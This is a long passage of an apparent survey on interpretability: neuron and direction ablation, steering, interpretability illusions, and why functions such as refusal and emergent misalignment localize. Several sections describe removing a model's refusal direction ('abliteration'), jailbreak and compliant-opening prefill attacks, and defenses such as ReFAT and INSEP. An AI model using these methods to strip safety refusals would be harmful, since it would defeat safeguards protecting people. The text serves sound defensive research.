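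The search procedure partly explains the sudden jump. The researchers ranked neurons by how much they reacted to noise in the input, then masked them in order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold, so the set without its last neuron had to fall short of that threshold. But the procedure did not require the other sets of three to be nearly harmless, or the final jump to be so large. The researchers think the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit, but redundancy would explain the numbers equally well.

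### General collapse and the loss of one behavior

In three models with about 70 billion parameters, masking the critical neurons reduced scores to zero on all seven benchmarks tested, which covered knowledge, science, programming, mathematics and following instructions. One of these benchmarks offers four answers per question, so guessing would score about 25 percent. A score of zero therefore suggests that the models no longer produced readable answers.

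Removing a few individual weights can have a similar effect. Earlier researchers named these super weights, and Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested them again in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Zeroing the published super weights multiplied perplexity by about 3,700 in OLMo-1B and 4,400 in OLMo-7B. Size alone doesn't explain this, since zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect.

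A multiple-choice test can make general collapse look like a moderate loss in one subject. Without its super weights, OLMo-7B could barely predict text, but its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. To answer correctly, the model just has to score the right option above three others, and it can still do this after a great deal of damage.

When removing a tiny fraction of a network makes it collapse, as masking four neurons did, the result shows that the network depends on those parts, but not that they perform a particular function. Removing the refusal direction or a number unit caused a more specific deficit, sparing most of the other behavior tested.

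### How far one neuron can be pushed

Adding activation can also break a network. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, added increasing amounts of a single neuron's output to the residual stream. Small amounts have no effect. Larger amounts may change one behavior while the text stays fluent, and still larger amounts make the text degenerate into repetition or nonsense. For example, amplifying one neuron in Qwen3-4B switches the output from English to Chinese, and amplifying one in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply when asked to add.

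Let g be the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream. A neuron's output is usually almost at right angles to the residual stream, so the cosine between the combined vector and the neuron's direction is

g / √(1 + g²)

Language and arithmetic switches happen at a cosine of about 0.3 (g ≈ 0.31). In the Qwen and Llama families, the text doesn't collapse until g reaches 1.4 to 1.7 (a cosine of 0.81 to 0.86), so there is a wide range where the behavior has changed but the text is still coherent. In Gemma models, the text collapses at g ≈ 0.31, which leaves almost no such range for these switches. The same amount of steering can therefore make a neuron look like a precise control in one model and a destructive one in another.

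Liu's method still has limited ability to predict the outcome. It correctly predicted whether coherent control was possible for 11 of 15 new neurons, while always giving the more common answer would have been right for 10. The switches also don't show what the neurons normally do. Even neurons selected because they respond to the relevant prompts usually contribute very little compared with the residual stream, so the experimenter has to push them far beyond their usual activity to change the behavior.

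### Directions that work through an unused route

An intervention can produce an activation vector outside the network's natural range even if each number in the vector is natural. Suppose a network's activation vectors never have a length above 5, and two of them are (4, 1) and (1, 4). Combining the first number of (4, 1) with the second number of (1, 4) gives (4, 4), which has a length of about 5.7. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, making every possible swap of this kind must eventually produce vectors outside the natural range, and reports that such vectors are also common in practice.

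Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a particularly misleading case. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units, which take the values (x, 0, x). The output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

The later layer does not use the first unit. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third transmits the input to the output. The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) combines the first two units and leaves out the third. The table shows interventions on an input of 1, some of which use values from an input of 5. The results of the removals are calculated from the same weights.

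| Intervention | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Give the third unit its value for 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Give the component along v its value for 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Zero the first unit | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Zero the second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Zero the third unit | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Remove direction v | (½, −½, 1) | 0 |

The direction v seems to carry the number, although neither of the two units it combines affects the intact network's output. Changing the component along v turns variation in the first unit, which has no effect, into activity in the second, which is normally inactive. Directional ablation is misleading in the same way. Removing v sets the second unit to −x/2, which cancels the third unit and makes the output zero for every input. Adding v raises the output, so the direction would pass tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

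Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. They used an optimization method to find a direction among one layer's neurons that seemed to represent which name came first. Swapping the component along this direction reduced the margin for the right name by 46.7 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Swapping the entire layer slightly increased the margin. A similar correction had much less effect on a direction that the same method found in the residual stream. Swapping the component along that direction reduced the margin by 140.7 percent before the correction and 127.5 percent after it, enough to reverse the margin in both cases.

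In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", arguing that the correction would also rule out the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They calculate that swapping along the second vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, or 20 percent of the way to 5.

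That result depends on leaving the second vector shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as a swap along a direction normally requires, brings the output to 5. The same happens with the misleading direction v, because the part of v that affects the output also points along (0, 2, 1). The correction therefore can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, but not the calculation behind those doubts.

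Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The direction in GPT-2's neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts may share a signal, so a part that reliably moves the margin halfway is significant even if it seldom changes the answer alone. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction would probably not work for any other facts.

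The two sides later came closer to agreement. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). That version concludes that the effect is strongest when a direction overfits a small data set. Researchers found it harder to settle how often the effect occurs in practice, partly because they had no ground truth about which interventions mislead, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes.

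The best-known refusal direction is less prone to this problem than a direction found purely by optimization. Arditi and colleagues computed it from the difference between natural activations, although they then chose among candidates by their effects. They also intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. The refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues are more suspect because they come from optimizing for the same effects that v has in the small network. One could check by measuring how much natural activations vary along the part of each direction that later layers use.

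## Why some functions behave as if they were localized

Compensation and side effects of the ablation don't explain the best examples of sharp deficits, such as those from removing a number unit or the refusal direction. A network could have spread either function over thousands of units, and there are at least four possible reasons why it didn't. Many parts of the network may feed into one decision, information may need protection as it passes through the network, late training may make only a small change, and training may not reward having a backup. All four could be true at once, but they make different predictions.

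### Storage and passage

A system can store a function in one place and send its signal through another. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, give an example from a chip that engineers fully understand, the processor of an early Atari game console. They used the methods of neuroscience to study a simulation of the chip. In one experiment, they removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

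Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Some of these were necessary for a single game, so a researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording warn that this would be badly wrong, because each transistor helps with some small operation, such as adding binary digits, in whatever program is running. The game is a list of instructions in memory, outside the processor. Presumably, when only one game fails, it needs an operation that the other games don't use.

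They add that the experiment could have been more informative if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation throughout. A transistor needed only for addition would then have been easy to identify as part of an adder. Starting a game involves many different operations, so knowing which game fails does little to identify which operation broke.

Ablating a direction in a neural network's activations blocks a signal regardless of its source, so it tests where the signal passes. To find where the network stores a behavior, a researcher has to change the weights, which hold what the network learned in training. The LSTM's number units also hold information, but only until the verb arrives, and they hold it because of their gate weights.

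### Many inputs to one decision

Refusal seems to depend on a variable with many inputs. Dozens of attention heads write the signal in OLMo-3, and Joad and colleagues found that many kinds of refusal behave as if they shared one control knob. Simple algebra explains why such a variable can be vulnerable. Suppose a model refuses whenever a later layer computes a positive score

score = w·x + b

from the activation vector x. Only the component of x along w affects the score. Removing that direction gives every request the same score, b, however many parts helped to produce x. Wherever a single weighted sum settles a yes-or-no question, one direction is therefore enough to abolish the decision. The harder question is why one direction works so well in a real model, where many heads and layers read the residual stream, each with its own weights.

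If many causes converge on one variable, unrelated ways of changing the outcome should all act through it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, using jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chat model into answering a harmful request. They compared four kinds: strings of tokens that a search algorithm appends to the request, rewordings that another language model refines step by step, rewordings from a genetic algorithm, and templates that people wrote. In three models, successful jailbreaks of all four kinds shifted the activations away from the refusal direction, and the alignment was much closer than chance would produce. When the researchers reset the activations' component along that direction to its average for the original requests without jailbreaks, the jailbreaks largely stopped working.

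The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because raising that component also makes models refuse harmless requests. Raising it would probably have stopped the jailbreaks even if they worked in some other way. The similarity of the shifts is more convincing, because the four kinds of jailbreak have little in common as text.

Convergence also occurs in emergent misalignment, the broad malice that models can learn from narrow bad examples. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on different kinds of bad advice. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction from the average difference between malicious and ordinary answers, then ranked 368 attention heads by how much each one pushed the activations in that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

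They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each copy with the outputs those heads would have had in the original model. The last column below compares the shift along the misalignment direction that the five heads alone produce in the original model with the shift that the whole training produced.

| Bad advice about | Malicious answers | With the top five heads reverted | With five random heads reverted | Share of the shift from the top five |
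|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 22% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 48% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 52% |

Several parts of the network evidently contribute to the direction, though unequally. Five heads account for at most about half of the shift, and reverting them removes much of the misalignment but not all of it. The answers came from only nine prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

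Convergence explains why a direction can matter more than any of the parts that write to it, but not why the LSTM relies on two individual units for grammatical number. Its output layer could have read a sum over hundreds of units just as easily.

### Information that has to survive a distance

Individual units may become important when a network has to keep information intact while it processes later inputs. An LSTM updates its memory at every word. If each word replaced a tenth of a stored value, 59 percent would be left after five words and 35 percent after ten. Each unit has its own gates, which can prevent this loss. To preserve a number spread over a hundred units, the network would have to learn to operate a hundred pairs of gates at the right moments. Learning to do this for one or two units is probably much easier.

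If this explanation is right, a network should depend on a few units much more when it has to carry information across a distance than when it doesn't. The number units fit this prediction, since removing them leaves short-distance agreement intact. The dependence should also be weaker in networks that can access earlier words directly. Transformers fit this prediction, since they have such access and no one has found a comparable pair of number units in them.

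However, transformers concentrate grammatical number along one direction, even though they can look back at earlier words and so don't need to protect this information from one word to the next. A chat model can also look back at a harmful request, yet refusal depends heavily on one direction. The need to protect information may therefore explain why a network depends on a few units, but not why it depends on a few directions.

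The evidence is indirect even for units, because LSTMs and transformers differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to train LSTMs on text with no long-distance agreement and check whether number units still form.

### A thin change to a finished network

Refusal might depend on very little if the late stage of training that teaches it only connects existing machinery to a new response. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through its training. Before chat training, the model rarely refused, and removing the direction of the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests had almost no effect. After the first stage of chat training, the model refused nearly all harmful requests, and removing that direction made it refuse fewer of them. Removing it had a much larger effect after later stages,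 although the direction had hardly changed. The later stages differed in both data and method, so we can't tell from this comparison what made the model more fragile.

Late training can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM acquired its number units while learning to predict text from scratch. If the behavior does lie in the small change made by late training, removing the relevant direction from that change should remove the behavior.

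Emergent misalignment allows a direct test, because researchers often produce it with an adapter, a small addition to the weights that leaves the original ones untouched. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) ran the test in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives their results:

| Where they removed the misalignment direction | Malicious answers |
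|---|---|
| Nowhere | 17% |
| From the activations at every layer | 0.25% |
| From the activations at one middle layer | 4% |
| From the learned weight update | 13% |

The signal passes almost entirely along this direction, but most of what produces it is stored elsewhere. In one adapter, the cosine between the direction and the vector that the adapter writes was only 0.04. Suppose an adapter writes a vector with a component of 0.04 along the misalignment direction and about 1 along some other direction. A later layer, unchanged by the fine-tuning, then adds twice the second component to the first:

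| Where the misalignment direction is removed | Component just after the adapter | Component one layer later |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.04 | 2.04 |
| From the adapter's weights | 0 | 2.00 |
| From the activations at every layer | 0 | 0 |

In this example, editing the adapter removes only 2 percent of the final signal, because the later layer rebuilds the rest. The real edit had a larger effect, so the small overlap may matter more than it does in the example. Removing the direction at a single layer left 4 percent of answers malicious, perhaps because later layers partly restored the signal.

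Nadaf found a similar contrast in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model process the same answers twice, once as spoken by a reckless person and once as spoken by a cautious one. The differences in activations defined a small subspace that was similar across medical, financial and sports advice and computer code. Nadaf then trained the model on bad examples while removing this subspace from its activations. None of its answers were malicious, compared with 27.7 percent after ordinary training and 27.5 percent when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same size.

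Preventing the weights from changing along the subspace made almost no difference: 26.6 percent of answers were malicious, compared with 26.7 percent in the matching control. In another test, Nadaf removed the subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream and then looked for the signal again. About 97 percent of it lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

The activation test succeeded, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked its ability to imitate any reckless adviser. The tests on activations and weights also trained different sets of weights. Still, both studies suggest that fine-tuning can produce a behavior by sending a signal into mechanisms the model already had. Such a change can be low-dimensional without lying along the direction whose removal stops the behavior.

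### No reward for a backup

Training adjusts weights to reduce the errors of the intact network. A backup that does nothing until another part fails has no effect on those errors, so ordinary training produces no gradient to improve it. In the Atari processor, an extreme example of a system without spares, 1,945 of 3,510 transistors were necessary for at least one of the three games, presumably because its designers had no reason to pay for duplicates.

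If the lack of reward explains fragility, training a network with parts missing should make it more robust. Dropout removes random units during training, and image classifiers trained this way tolerated about as much damage as they were trained with. Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to refusal in refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). For each training batch, they recomputed the refusal direction from random harmful and harmless requests. They then set the harmful requests' component along that direction to the average for harmless requests, and trained the model to refuse them anyway. They used the average because setting the component to zero had noticeably damaged performance in early tests.

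Yu and colleagues report that the method made three models much more resistant to jailbreaks. But a jailbreak changes the prompt, which is a different test from removing the direction inside the trained model. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, ran that test on several defenses, including ReFAT and a method of their own called INSEP. They scored harm from 0 to 1 by how far a model complied with harmful requests. They also tested a simpler attack that makes the model continue from a compliant opening such as "I'm happy to help with that". For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the scores were:

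| Extra training | Harm after removing the refusal direction | Harm after a compliant opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.101 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.528 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.022 |

Brugere and colleagues used ReFAT's published default settings to train the model to refuse without the direction. The training hardly helped when they computed a new direction and removed it. This is surprising if the backup explanation is right, but the test may not have been fair. The retrained model was much worse than the untreated model at resisting a compliant opening, so the default settings may have suited it badly.

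A backup signal might also fail to help because of geometry. Suppose harmless requests produce no refusal signal, while every harmful request raises both the main signal and a backup signal by 4. The average difference between the two kinds of request is then (4, 4), a single direction, and removing it removes both signals. The backup survives only to the extent that it varies separately from the main signal. If one harmful request produces (6, 2) and another produces (2, 6), the average is still (4, 4), but removing that direction leaves (2, −2) and (−2, 2). A defense against this kind of ablation therefore needs different requests to cause refusal along different directions.

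INSEP attacks the average difference itself. It trains a small adapter to keep the model's replies the same while reducing the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues measure this separation as

d = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the averages are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, then d = 16/2 = 8, and the two groups hardly overlap. Moving the averages to 4.5 and 3.5 reduces d to 0.5, and the groups overlap heavily. INSEP recomputes the direction at every training step and focuses on the requests that are still easiest to separate. The trained Qwen2.5 model refused about 6 percent of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, compared with 5 percent before training, so it did not resist the ablation simply by refusing everything.

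The result shows that refusal can survive an ablation that normally removes it, but not that INSEP spread refusal across the network. The signal could have moved to a direction that the average difference misses. Wollschläger and colleagues searched ordinary models for the most damaging direction, but Brugere and colleagues did not test the defended model against an attacker who does this. Brugere and colleagues also estimated the refusal direction mostly from prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training data.

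### Teaching refusal in other ways

Refusal may be fragile partly because models learn it mainly as a way to begin a reply. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training affects little beyond the first few tokens of the output. If a model learns only to start with "I cannot", an attacker who supplies a different start may get past most of what it learned. Qi and colleagues proposed adding training examples in which the model recovers after a harmful opening. INSEP includes a version of this training, which probably explains its low score against compliant openings.

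Labunets connects these repeated openings to the refusal direction. Every token k has a vector of output weights, w_k, and the model currently gives it a probability p_k. When the training example begins with token r, a gradient step pushes the final activation along

w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

If every refusal begins with "I", the first term is the same for all of them, although the sum in brackets varies with the model's predictions. Thousands of requests about different dangers then push the activations partly in the same direction. If the refusals begin with different words, the pushes differ.

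Labunets measures how varied the openings are by their stable rank, which roughly counts the directions that contain most of the variation. For the openings, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common first token. The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin with "I", 1.25 if 80 percent do, and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings. When Labunets compared the OLMo-2 model's activations on 60 harmful requests with its average activations on harmless ones, the stable rank was only about 1 to 3, so most of the variation lay along very few directions.

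To check the connection, Labunets calculated how further training steps on the first token would change the activations in a middle layer. The main direction of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring the sign. Training on refusals would move the activations along the refusal direction in the opposite way from training on compliant or random text. These steps were hypothetical and started from a finished model, so they don't establish how the refusal direction first formed.

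In a second experiment, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, stopping once a copy refused at least 60 percent of them. Depending on the copy, the training refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. With more varied first words, the refusals occupied more directions, and removing the average difference prevented fewer refusals. The copies gave similar numbers of refusals before the removal, so a stronger tendency to refuse doesn't explain the result. However, the model was small and could already refuse requests before this training, and Labunets doubts that varying the first words alone would be a complete defense.

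Abu Shairah and colleagues went further by changing the whole refusal. They trained three chat models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a reply that gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then explains why the request is unethical. They also included 5,711 ordinary requests to keep the models useful. After training, they computed new refusal directions and chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70 percent of replies coherent.

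| Model | Original model after removal | Extended-refusal model after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 13.6% | 96.7% |

All six models refused at least 93 percent of harmful requests before the removal. After extended-refusal training, removing the direction did more damage to other abilities. Llama 2's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 46.4 to 41.8 percent with this training, but only from 47.5 to 46.8 percent without it. The training seems to have mixed refusal with other abilities, as one would expect if it had spread the function.

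Two other explanations are possible. The comparison models had no extra training with short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from more refusal training. The longer replies may also have made the refusal signal appear later. Abu Shairah and colleagues computed the direction from activations on the prompt, but their models write a neutral overview before refusing. If these models determine whether to refuse only when they reach the refusal, a direction computed from the prompt could miss the signal even if a single direction still carries it later.

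In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared training methods more evenly by training base versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 on the same requests in two ways. One method used ordinary examples of good replies, and the other added reasoning about why each request was safe or harmful. In Llama and Qwen, ordinary training produced a refusal signal that peaked in the middle layers, while training with reasoning produced one that grew gradually through the network.

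A signal can spread over more layers without coming from more parts of the model. In Llama, the part with the largest effect on refusal was a single attention head after ordinary training and a single layer of neurons after training with reasoning. In Gemma, all the tested parts had fairly similar effects after ordinary training, but uneven effects after training with reasoning. The training method clearly changed how each model refused, but whether it concentrated or spread refusal depended on the model and on what the researchers measured.

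### How much depends on the teaching

In the training experiments, models that refuse equally well differ in how much they depend on one direction, so localization is not a property of refusal itself. The same behavior can be easy or hard to abolish with the same kind of ablation, depending on how the training replies are worded and whether the training penalizes a separable signal.

The function still seems to limit how much training can change its localization. Grammatical-number units formed repeatedly in different LSTMs, and image classifiers kept class-selective directions near the output even when training penalized selectivity. A network that must choose one verb form or one class has to bring the relevant information together somewhere, but training affects how early it does so and how many directions it uses.

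Emergent misalignment at first seemed to have a location that didn't depend on the training data. In the study by Soligo and colleagues, a direction from one model removed 90 and 78 percent of the misalignment in two models trained on other data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this doesn't hold for all training data. They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, one on bad medical advice and one on insecure code, and computed a misalignment direction from each. They then tried both directions on the medical model:

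| Direction removed from the medical model | Malicious answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

The two directions had an average cosine of −0.04, so removing the second would not directly remove much of the medical model's own signal. That explains why the removal didn't help, but not why it made the model worse. It may have removed something that was keeping the answers harmless. The comparison had no random direction as a control, so some of the increase could also have come from general damage to the model.

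The format of the training data seems to matter more than its subject. In a Qwen model, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from conversations about unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same medical advice as computer code, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original medical direction. The direction from the tastes rewritten as code had a cosine of −0.12 with the original medical direction.
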